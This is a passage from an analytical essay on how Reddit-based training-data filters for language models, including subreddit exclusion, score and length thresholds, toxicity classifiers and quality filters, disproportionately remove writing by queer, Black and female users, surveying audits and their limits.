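This puts small communities at a disadvantage. Suppose each reader of a comment has a 2% chance of upvoting it, and nobody downvotes. With 50 readers, the chance that it gets fewer than two upvotes is

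0.98^50 + 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 74%

With 200 readers, the chance that the comment scores below 3 points is 9%, and with 500 it is 0.05%. The comment is the same in each case, but a subreddit for deaf gay men will have far fewer readers than one for football. Real readers don't vote independently, and members of small subreddits may upvote more often, which would narrow the gap. Researchers could check this by comparing the share of comments that reach 3 points in subreddits of different sizes.

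Large general subreddits have many voters, but few of them belong to any given minority. If a woman describes harassment in a subreddit about video games, a mostly male audience votes on her comment. If they find her tiresome and give the comment a low score, the filter removes it from the corpus. Voters in a subreddit for women would be more likely to sympathise.

A minimum score works reasonably well against an abusive visitor to a friendly subreddit, but badly against a subreddit that is abusive throughout, because its members upvote the abuse. Reddit said that members of r/The_Donald posted more rule-breaking content than average and upvoted it, so a minimum score would have kept much of the worst material there. A developer who filters by score therefore still needs some kind of list of subreddits to exclude.

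Soldaini and colleagues adapted their filters from an earlier pipeline by Henderson and colleagues, and set a lower minimum length for opening posts than for comments because they found the posts to be of higher quality. They also tested whether to join comments into threads by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on each version of the data. The model trained on comments as separate documents did best on tests of common sense and general knowledge, so Dolma keeps comments separate, and each one has to meet the minimum length by itself.

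In a support group, that probably removes answers more often than questions, because people asking for help tend to explain their situation at length, while many replies are only two or three sentences long. The filtered data would include a frightened teenager's post about telling her parents, but few of the reassuring replies. The tests that Soldaini and colleagues used would not have revealed this, because none of them covered how people treat each other in such conversations.

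Moderators' removals can help a minority group or harm it, depending on who the moderators are. The moderators of r/blackladies delete racist posts, and Dolma's rule keeps those posts out of the corpus. But a moderator of a large subreddit that forbids politics might remove a transgender woman's post about her first day at work as political, and the rule would exclude that post too. Dropping posts that their authors deleted is easier to defend. A teenager who takes down a coming-out post because a classmate has found her account presumably doesn't want it in a training corpus.

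Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that "quality filter" is a misleading name, since such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

### Subreddits that attack or support the same group

Choosing text by its source makes sense only if the source is a good guide to what people say there. Saleem and three co-authors tested this on pairs of subreddits, one hostile to a group and one meant to support it. They found the 15 words most typical of each subreddit's topics, then divided the number of words shared by the pair's two lists by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means identical lists. They also trained simple classifiers to tell which subreddit of a pair a comment came from, using only the frequencies of individual words. The last column gives the results for one of these, a logistic regression.

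| Target | Hostile subreddit (comments) | Supportive subreddit (comments) | Shared vocabulary | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | r/CoonTown (350,851) | r/racism (9,778) | 0.28 | 79% |
| Fat people | r/fatpeoplehate (1,577,681) | r/loseit (658,515) | 0.76 | 85% |
| Women | r/TheRedPill (51,504) | r/TwoXChromosomes (66,390) | 0.50 | 78% |

The two subreddits in a pair discuss much the same things, so a list of topic words can't separate them. But they use words differently enough that a simple program could tell them apart about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pair with the most shared vocabulary was the easiest to sort. This may be partly because one of the two, r/loseit, is for people trying to lose weight and not really for defending fat people, and its members write about calories and exercise in a way that people mocking strangers do not.

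The classifiers learned to recognise comments from particular subreddits rather than hatred itself, because Saleem treated everything in a hostile subreddit as hateful, while admitting that some of it was ordinary chatter, such as complaints about moderation. This hardly matters for subreddit exclusion, because few people would miss the chatter in r/CoonTown. The study also supports the main advantage of exclusion, which is that it removes hostile comments that keyword methods miss. One r/CoonTown comment missed by a classifier trained on keywords read, "Are they going to burn their own town again?" It contains no slur or group name, and only the setting makes it clear who "they" are. However, some comments from elsewhere on Reddit that were misclassified as coming from r/CoonTown were openly racist, so excluding hostile subreddits doesn't remove all the hostility.

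A later chapter of the thesis, which is also the study by Kurrek and colleagues, looked at how people use slurs in different subreddits. The researchers collected 40,000 Reddit comments, each containing a slur for gay men, Black people or transgender people. They deliberately drew on supportive, hostile and general subreddits, and had 20 annotators from varied backgrounds label how each comment used the slur. After they removed some unusable comments, the results were:

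| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To express contempt | 20,531 | 52% |
| To discuss, quote, object to or recall it | 16,729 | 42% |
| In an unrelated sense | 1,998 | 5% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1% |

For every reclaimed use of a slur, the sample contained 37 contemptuous uses and 30 comments that discussed, quoted or objected to slurs. A blocklist would delete all of them, so nearly half of what it removed from this sample would not have been contemptuous. The proportion for Reddit as a whole could be quite different, since the researchers sought out supportive subreddits.

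How people used slurs varied widely by subreddit. In r/CoonTown and r/The_Donald, most of the slurs expressed contempt. In general subreddits such as r/politics and r/videos, about half did, and in most supportive subreddits contempt was rare. A significant share of the slurs in r/askgaybros and r/rupaulsdragrace were reclaimed. In r/cars, the slur for transgender people was usually short for "transmission". A developer who wanted to remove contemptuous slurs and keep the others could therefore do much better by filtering on the subreddit rather than the word.

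The apparent exception was r/transgendercirclejerk, where transgender people parody the hostility they face. The annotators labelled many of its comments contemptuous. When the researchers relabelled 100 of these using the users' histories and the full threads, 44 of the labels changed. The true number of reclaimed slurs is therefore probably higher than 553. A developer who excluded subreddits based on their counts of contemptuous slurs might well have excluded this one.

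This research supports choosing by subreddit when someone has worked out whether the community attacks a group or supports it. The lists behind GODEL and Dolma instead use whether Reddit banned the subreddit and how often its members used the NSFW tag. A ban under the 2020 policy is fairly good evidence of hostility, but the NSFW tag is hardly evidence of it, since the tag is likely to be common wherever people discuss sex, surgery or their bodies. Saleem suggests a more relevant criterion. He had a program place similar subreddits close together, and hostile subreddits ended up near each other, as did supportive ones. Developers could use this method to find candidates for a list, then read some of the comments before excluding anything.

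### What it would take to measure the loss

None of the three pipeline papers gives removal rates by group. Soldaini and colleagues say that they rarely know who wrote a text, and they leave statistics about groups of people to future work. But Dolma stores each Reddit document with the name of its subreddit, which would let a researcher measure part of the loss. The researcher could count the comments from r/askgaybros in the Pushshift archive and in Dolma, then compare the loss with that of a general subreddit of similar size. Applying the published rules one at a time would also show whether the exclusion list, the minimum score or the minimum length caused most of the loss.

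The archive is now the harder part to get because Pushshift stopped distributing it after Reddit changed its terms, although unofficial copies still circulate. The count would also use subreddits as a proxy for groups, so it would miss, for instance, gay men who mention their husbands in a cooking subreddit.

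## Scoring comments with a toxicity classifier

After excluding subreddits and low-scoring comments, Soldaini and colleagues ran the rest of Dolma's Reddit text through two toxicity classifiers. Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can account for the context of a potentially offensive word. How well it does this depends largely on its training examples.

### From a comment to a score

The training examples came from the Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public collection of forum comments. Human annotators had given each comment any number of six tags ("toxic", "severe toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate") or none. For a "hate" classifier, Soldaini and colleagues used the untagged comments and those tagged only "obscene" as harmless examples, and all the others as hateful ones. Calling another user an idiot therefore counts as "hate" as much as attacking Muslims does. For an "NSFW"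 classifier, they used the comments tagged "obscene" as bad examples and the rest as harmless ones.

They trained both classifiers with fastText, a simple program that can score text very quickly. Speed matters because Dolma's raw text came to about 200 terabytes. In its basic form, fastText in effect learns a weight for each word, which is positive if the word is typical of the bad examples and negative if it is typical of the good ones. To score a sentence, it averages the weights of the words and turns the average, m, into a number between 0 and 1:

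score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The filter removes the sentence if its score is above the threshold, which is 0.4 in Dolma.

Suppose "dyke" has a weight of 20 and every other word has a weight of −1. The woman's comment about her first dyke march has 17 words, so m is (20 − 16) / 17, or about 0.24, and the score is 0.56, so the filter removes it. The hostile comment about the new neighbour has 11 words and scores 0.71. A threshold of 0.6 would keep the first comment and remove the second, but only because the first is longer. "Happy dyke march!" would score 0.998, while a 40-word sentence containing the word once would score 0.38 and be kept. Blocklists remove long texts more often, but here the other words in a long sentence lower the average.

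Real weights vary from word to word, and programmers can also set fastText to learn weights for short phrases. "Dyke march" could then get its own negative weight, but only if the phrase appeared in enough of the training comments.

Dolma's classifiers remove single sentences, which keeps more text than deleting whole comments but can leave gaps. If someone writes, "My dad called me a dyke and threw my bag into the yard. My aunt drove two hours to fetch me," the filter might delete the first sentence and keep the second, so the training data would include the aunt's help but not why it was needed.

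Soldaini and colleagues point out that their NSFW classifier targets toxic text on sexual or obscene subjects, not sexual text in general. Its training examples reflect that distinction, but a classifier that averages word weights may not be able to apply it. If the training comments use "anal" mostly in insults, a nurse's advice about anal sex will also get a high score.

Other developers have disclosed less about their classifiers. According to Soldaini and colleagues, OpenAI used word lists and its own classifiers to remove erotic and other prohibited documents from GPT-4's training data. Google used Perspective API, a scoring service from its Jigsaw unit, to identify toxic text for its model PaLM 2, but didn't publish the threshold.

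### Choosing the threshold

Soldaini and colleagues compared two thresholds on web pages from Common Crawl, not on Reddit. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The 0.4 threshold, which they call "high", is the more lenient of the two because a sentence needs a higher score before the filter removes it.

The second threshold, 0.0004, is a thousand times lower than the first but removed only about five times as much, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore change little, but lowering it to 0.0004 removes some of the many sentences that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless.

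This could make the filter much more likely to remove sentences because they mention an identity. In the formula above, a sentence with an average weight of −8 scores 0.0003 and passes the strict threshold. If adding the word "transgender" raises the average to −7.5, the score rises to about 0.0006, and the filter removes the sentence. At a threshold of 0.4, the same word would make no difference. Soldaini and colleagues don't report which groups' writing was in the additional quarter or so of the web text that the strict threshold removed.

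They trained a small language model on each version of the data, and the strict threshold generally gave better results on tests of common sense and general knowledge. They still chose 0.4 because the strict filter would have left too little text, and they planned to use stricter thresholds in later versions. Their stated reasons for this choice do not include false positives.

### Dolma's check across varieties of English

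Soldaini and colleagues checked whether their classifier treated varieties of English differently. They took unfiltered Reddit comments from country-specific subreddits with more than 50,000 comments each and calculated the share the classifier marked as toxic. At every threshold, the shares for any two countries differed by less than 5%, which they took as a sign of "little to no bias".

This is weak evidence. They call the country subreddits a crude proxy for dialect, since the method assumes that most commenters live in the country and speak its variety of English. It also assumes that people in every country post about the same proportion of toxic comments. And if the 5% means percentage points, a classifier could pass this test while flagging comments from one country twice as often as those from another, such as 8% and 4%.

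The check also compared countries, so it is little evidence about minorities within a country, and it didn't include AAE. This omission is surprising because Soldaini and colleagues could have run the classifier on the AAE tweets they used when measuring how well their language models predicted different kinds of text. They acknowledge in a footnote that existing methods of predicting toxicity discriminate against minority groups.

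### How classifiers learn to penalise groups

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes toxic examples from non-toxic ones, including words that aren't abusive. Suppose annotators tag 10% of all training comments as toxic but 60% of those containing "gay", because commenters mostly use the word as an insult. "Gay" then gets a positive weight, and a comment like "I'm gay" has almost no other words to offset it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces the discovery of this problem to a 2018 study, which found that identity mentions can become false signals of toxicity if overrepresented in the abusive examples. This can happen even if annotators label every comment correctly.

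Features of a dialect can become false signals in the same way, and in this case the labels themselves are often doubtful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also summarises the best-known study, by Sap and colleagues (2019), which found that features of AAE were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its author identified as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found that every classifier predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for AAE than for standard American English.

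A higher rate of predicted abuse doesn't prove that the classifier is wrong, since one sample of tweets may contain more abuse than another. An experiment by Sap and colleagues is better evidence. Annotators who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The text was the same, so at least some of the original labels depended on the annotators not having that information. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a 2019 estimate that up to 46% of harmless AAE text can be wrongly labelled abusive.

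The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators the dialect isn't a complete solution, because it can also bring out their prejudices. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic, and African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these annotators' ratings than to the others'.

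Sap and colleagues did not establish which features of AAE cause the bias. To find out, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (*Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, 2022) trained two classifiers on different collections of labelled tweets. Both classifiers were based on BERT, an early Google language model that, unlike basic fastText, takes word order into account. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's dialect model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE.

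Next they took about 6,000 of these tweets that contained swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder one of similar meaning. "Ass" became "butt", for example, and the reclaimed n-word became "man". The classifiers then gave these labels:

| Label (classifier) | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate (first) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (second) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
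| Hate (second) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The fall from 27.9% to 5.5% is the most informative result, because a friendly greeting between Black friends isn't hate speech, whichever word for "friend" it uses. The 96.2% figure is less informative, because any text with profanity counted as offensive in the first classifier's training data, whether or not it hurt anyone.

After the rewording, the first classifier still labelled 64.1% of the tweets offensive, compared with 28.5% of all 50,000. Imperfect rewording may explain some of this, since only 78% of a sample of 50 tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But some labels seem arbitrary. One reworded tweet complained that too many people had relationship or "man" problems, and the first classifier changed its label from "offensive" to "hate".

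Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues searched for four kinds of AAE construction, such as the "be" in "he be working out", which marks a habit. Tweets containing these constructions got "offensive" labels about as often as AAE tweets in general. Harris and colleagues didn't compare the tweets with standard English equivalents, so they could not have detected a penalty that applies to the whole dialect. Still, the results suggest that much of what a classifier penalises in AAE is vocabulary that a blocklist would also catch.

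### Tests on slurs and queer slang

Most of these studies used tweets. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) sorted Reddit comments containing slurs into the same four uses as Kurrek and colleagues did, and compared Perspective API with two classifiers trained for this task. The table shows how often each one marked a slur as derogatory.

| Use of the slur | Perspective API | Logistic regression | BERT |
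|---|---|---|---|
| To express contempt | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| To discuss, quote or object to it | 53% | 22% | 10% |
| Reclaimed | 53% | 61% | 47% |
| In an unrelated sense | 11% | 17% | 6% |

Perspective API flagged just over half of both the reclaimed slurs and those that people were discussing or quoting. BERT did much better on discussion and quotation, so a classifier can learn to recognise when someone is objecting to a slur. But BERT still flagged nearly half of the reclaimed slurs. One likely reason is that its training data contained few of them, since they made up only about 1% of Kurrek and colleagues' sample. Reclaimed slurs may also be harder to recognise from the text alone.

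In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether the speaker's identity accounts for the difficulty. They chose 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, each using a slur in a way that was potentially not derogatory. To create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex, they replaced the slur in each tweet with each of eight words in turn, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy". Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the posts twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once supposing otherwise.

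The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member of the group had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had. The text was the same in both cases, so no classifier given only the text can match both sets of judgements. At best it can infer who the writer is from clues in the text.

Some posts contain clues that the author belongs to the group, such as the phrase "some of us". Dorn and colleagues identified 464 posts clearly written by group members and ran five systems on them: Perspective API, the classifier Detoxify, and the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They scored each system on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful posts that were flagged). No system scored above 0.24, even when the prompt stated that the author belonged to the group and gave worked examples.

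An F1 this low exaggerates the problem, because precision is bound to be poor when hardly any posts are harmful. The false positive rate is more informative, and it can be estimated from the published figures. All the recall values are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. If so, Perspective API wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless posts, and GPT-3.5, without extra help, about 59%. By the same kind of calculation, GPT-3.5 flagged about 84% of all the posts in the main test but only 60% of those with clear clues that the author belonged to the group, so it apparently did respond to those clues, but not nearly enough.

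The language models' scores also depended heavily on which slur filled the blank. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores, but no more than 5% of that in the annotators' judgements. These rates don't apply to queer people's posts in general, because Dorn and colleagues selected only tweets with slurs that Detoxify had already rated as highly toxic.

Error rates are lower on *SLAyiNG*, a broader collection by Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025). They took over 500 queer slang terms from glossaries and Wiktionary and searched for sentences using them, mostly on Reddit but also in film subtitles and podcasts. Many of the terms, such as "mother" and "read", also have everyday meanings, so a language model discarded most of the irrelevant sentences before people checked the rest. The researchers kept 3,405 sentences that the annotators considered harmless,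 and 33 volunteers then checked a sample.

They ran two classifiers on these sentences with a threshold of 0.5. Dolma's hate classifier marked 7.81% (about 266) as toxic, and a version of HateBERT marked 31.16% (about 1,061). All of these are false positives by the annotators' standard.

The 7.81% figure for Dolma is the closest there is to a direct measurement of how much queer writing on Reddit its classifier removes. It is lower than the earlier studies might suggest, but Veloso and colleagues didn't run the classifier on harmless Reddit sentences without queer slang, so it is unclear whether the figure is unusually high. The real filter would probably remove somewhat more, because Dolma also uses the NSFW classifier and a slightly lower threshold. Veloso and colleagues also left 121 sentences out of the public collection because the annotators weren't sure whether they were harmful, although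 members of the group seemed to have written them. The removal rate for those sentences might well have been higher.

The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of slang. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with drag slang, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", scored just as high. Much of this vocabulary comes from Black and Latino communities. "Cunty", a compliment in drag slang, probably scores high because the classifiers recognize only the insult it comes from. Dolma's classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang, while HateBERT gave its highest to bisexual women's.

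HateBERT's higher error rate may be partly due to its training data. Its developers further trained BERT on about 43 million tokens of Reddit comments, according to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021). The comments all came from subreddits that Reddit had banned for hateful or offensive language, as *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) explains. This gave the model many examples of abusive language, but it may also have taught the model to associate words for queer people with hostility, since few people in those subreddits would have used them kindly.

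Nobody has shown that training on the banned subreddits caused the errors. The version that Veloso and colleagues tested came from the makers of ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of subtly hateful statements, and a classifier built to catch subtle hatred may flag more text of every kind. Isolating the effect of the subreddits would require training ordinary BERT on the same labelled examples and running it on the same sentences. Meta used a HateBERT classifier trained on ToxiGen to measure toxicity in Llama 2's training data, but apparently not to remove any of it. If the classifier's error rate was similar there, some of what it counted as toxic was harmless queer slang.

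### Whether newer language models judge better

Perspective API, the classifier in many of these studies, will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Researchers will then be unable to repeat the studies that used it. Its influence will last longer, though, because Detoxify and Dolma's classifiers were both trained on comments that Jigsaw released.

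Many websites are replacing such classifiers with large language models, which can apply a written policy to a post. In principle, these models should be better at recognising reclaimed slurs, since they were trained on far more text containing such slurs. To test this, researchers need posts that members of the targeted groups have judged.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues published such a collection in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026). It has 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) and the b-word (for women). The posts come mainly from Twitter and existing hate speech collections, not from Reddit. The researchers recruited Black, LGBTQ and female annotators through professional networks in AI, and 21 people completed the task. They judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed, assuming the poster belonged to the group it targets, and whether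 a moderation system should report the post as hate speech.

Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with the share of annotators who wanted to report each post. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators supposed the author was Black and 0.14 when they supposed the author was not. Perspective API therefore scored these posts much as annotators would have if none of the authors were Black, and it gave each post a score of at least 0.40. For the f-word, the two gaps were almost equal. For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the annotators' judgements about a female author.

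In *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026), Chance and Chang used the same posts to test eight newer systems. Four were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat. The other four were guardrail models, which mark a deployed system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Chance and Chang compared each system's label, reclaimed or derogatory, with the annotators' majority view.

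They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The annotators labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed. A model that labeled a random half of the posts as reclaimed would match the annotators on about 50% of posts. If a model used that label just as often but matched them on 65%, its kappa would be (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.30.

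The eight systems had kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and no system beat that unless its prompt included definitions of reclaimed use. Guardrail models were not consistently better or worse than general ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two.

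Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. Their data can't establish this, though they may be right, because the annotators hardly agreed with each other either. Chance and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random agreement. On whether a slur was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models' results were also best for the b-word and worst for the n-word. If Black annotators agree on the n-word no more often than they would at random, the majority view of a few of them is close to random, and even someone who interpreted every comment correctly would get a kappa near zero.

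The models' task also differed slightly from that of the annotators, who had to assume that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt did not include this assumption, so a model that called a post derogatory because an outsider might have written it would be counted as wrong. WildGuard's results need similar caution because the Allen Institute built it to check requests to chatbots, not posts on social media.

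The low agreement shows that recruiting annotators from the right group doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Some annotators disagreed about what a post meant, and others about whether anyone should use the word at all. A classifier trained on the majority view would learn a single answer despite these disagreements.

The systems in the audit date from around 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do. Chance and Chang also tested moderation, not the filtering of training data. Each wrong moderation decision silences someone or leaves abuse in front of its target. Losing one comment from a training corpus hardly matters, but a small bias repeated over billions of comments can change how much of a particular group's writing a model is trained on. To measure that effect, researchers would need removal rates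 on large samples of ordinary Reddit comments, including the many that contain no slur.

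## What happens when several filters are run on the same text

Developers usually combine filters. To get into Dolma, a Reddit comment had to come from a permitted subreddit, be long enough, have enough upvotes and then pass two toxicity classifiers. Small losses of a group's text at each step could add up to a large one, or one filter could partly offset another. Researchers have compared filters by running several on the same text, though the main audits used web pages, not Reddit comments.

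### What developers disclose about their filters

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of training data. Developers use blocklists, toxicity classifiers or quality filters, choose pages that Reddit users linked to, train only on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, block listed websites, involve people in building the dataset, or apply their company's own safety policy.

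Several models appear under more than one heading. OpenAI used both Reddit links and a quality filter for GPT-3, and Google used both rules and classifiers for its Gemma models.

The makers of early models such as BERT did not filter for harm. After Bender and colleagues' paper, some developers published their filters and even the unfiltered data, but most recent reports include neither. In its report on Gemma, Google says only that rules and classifiers removed "harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models whose reports mention no such filtering, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. The list may be too long, since it includes GPT-4, for which OpenAI did disclose that it had removed erotic text. They mention Dolma's comparison of varieties of English as an exception to the general neglect of minority groups.

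### Seven filters on sentences that name people

Because few developers publish what they removed, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters themselves. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. A program found people's names in the text and looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

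The table shows the average number of mentions per sample and the share that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase's list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
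| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The five filters that look for harmful text mostly removed sentences about women more often than sentences about men. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed sentences, but was not in the top five before filtering. The men's most common occupations hardly changed. A developer who wants to remove pornography will therefore remove more sentences about women than about men, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

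The two quality filters did the opposite, and on a much larger scale. The one based on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Shutterstock's list would lower that share to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%.

The Reddit-based filter removes a third of the sentences that mention women, but women make up a larger share of the people mentioned in the remaining text than they did before filtering. This complicates the claim that filtering erases women. Anyone who claims that a filter erases a group should therefore say whether they mean the amount of text about the group or its share of the corpus.

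A larger share isn't necessarily good for women either, because it doesn't measure how the remaining sentences describe them. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. Used alone, it would raise the proportion of flagged sentences by about a quarter. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Some flagged sentences are false positives, but these quality filters can't replace a filter for abuse.

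The study covers only text about people well known enough to be in the database, so it can't show how often the filters remove what ordinary women write about themselves.

### How losses multiply

If the first filter removes a share r₁ of a group's text, the second removes a share r₂ of what is left, and so on, then the share that survives is

kept = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Suppose a developer applies Shutterstock's list, Hatebase's list and Dolma's classifier, and each removes the same share of the remaining text as it did of the full sample. Together, the three filters would keep 94.5% of the mentions of Western women (0.958 × 0.995 × 0.991) and 97.0% of the mentions of Western men (0.977 × 0.996 × 0.997). If the developer also applied the Reddit-based quality filter, a larger share of the mentions of women would remain (63%) than of the mentions of men (54%).

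When every filter removes a larger share of the same group's text, small differences compound. If five filters each keep a group's text 10% less often than other text, the group's text gets through all five only 0.9⁵, or 59%, as often as the rest. Each filter might still look acceptable when tested separately.

Real filters are not independent, so multiplying their removal rates gives only an estimate. Filters that look for the same thing often catch the same sentences. In the audit, Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, including about 948 that both flagged. Running both would remove about 3,856 sentences, 46% more than Dolma's classifier alone.

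Filters that tend to keep different kinds of text can remove more together than the formula predicts. Suppose a harm filter would flag 50 of 1,000 sentences. The Reddit-based quality filter would keep 550 of the 1,000, including about 35 of those 50, so the harm filter would then remove 6.3% of the remaining sentences instead of 5%.

On Reddit, the toxicity classifier may account for only a small part of the difference in how much text is kept from each subreddit. Suppose 15% of comments in both a support subreddit and a football subreddit are long enough for a corpus. Of these, 40% in the support subreddit and 80% in the football subreddit reach the minimum score, and the classifier then keeps 90% and 98% of those. The corpus would include 5.4% of the support comments and 11.8% of the football comments. In this invented example, the minimum score causes most of the gap, and a researcher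 who tested only the classifier would miss this effect.

### Whose writing quality filters keep

Quality filters removed far more text than any other kind of filter in the audit, so the kinds of text they favour could matter more than a blocklist's errors. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased GPT-3 quality filter, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data on each school's area.

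Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but the individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, as was a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. The school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

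Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Other things being equal, articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and each doubling of length added about 9 points. A short first-person account of coming out would probably score low on all of these criteria. But Gururangan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to social media, so these exact numbers aren't reliable for Reddit comments.

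The filter's scores were also a poor measure of quality in the usual sense. It scored articles from reliable and unreliable news sites about equally. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays about advertising scored high, while those about travelling in a group, which often described personal experiences, scored low.

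*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on a much broader collection of 10.3 million websites. It used each site's "about" page to find out who had made the site, then applied the filters to another page from the same site. Some filters assessed page quality, and others checked whether a page was in English.

The results again depended heavily on subject. One filter gave higher scores to pages that resembled those linked from Reddit. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, 43% of the pages by game developers survived. When they removed only the lowest 10%, they lost 31% of the pages by home inspectors. This filter seems to favor topics that interest Reddit users, so a group that writes mostly about other things would score lower even if identity had no effect on the scores.

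Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay for editing, but nearly all of them favoured individuals, even among pages on the same subject. For example, a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Many of the organisations' pages were product listings with little continuous text, so this result is consistent with the lower scores for first-person writing in school newspapers.

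The filters for English also removed some English writing. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others contained names that the filter misidentified as another language. Such filters could also remove comments by Reddit users who switch between English and Spanish.

Lucy and colleagues did not compare pages by race or gender, because fewer people state these on such pages and guesses could be wrong. They tested each filter separately, although they note that developers combine filters.

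To compare dialects, Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages that Blodgett's model had rated at least 80% likely to be in either African American English (AAE) or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE pages lower average scores than the White-aligned pages, which makes the AAE pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

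These results are hard to interpret. Native speakers who checked C4 found that most pages with ratings this high contain no features of the dialect. Some of those pages are lists of search terms, which a quality filter ought to remove. The AAE pages were also shorter on average, at about 510 words or tokens against 785, and at least some quality filters are more likely to keep long texts. A fairer test would compare AAE and White-aligned texts of the same type and length.

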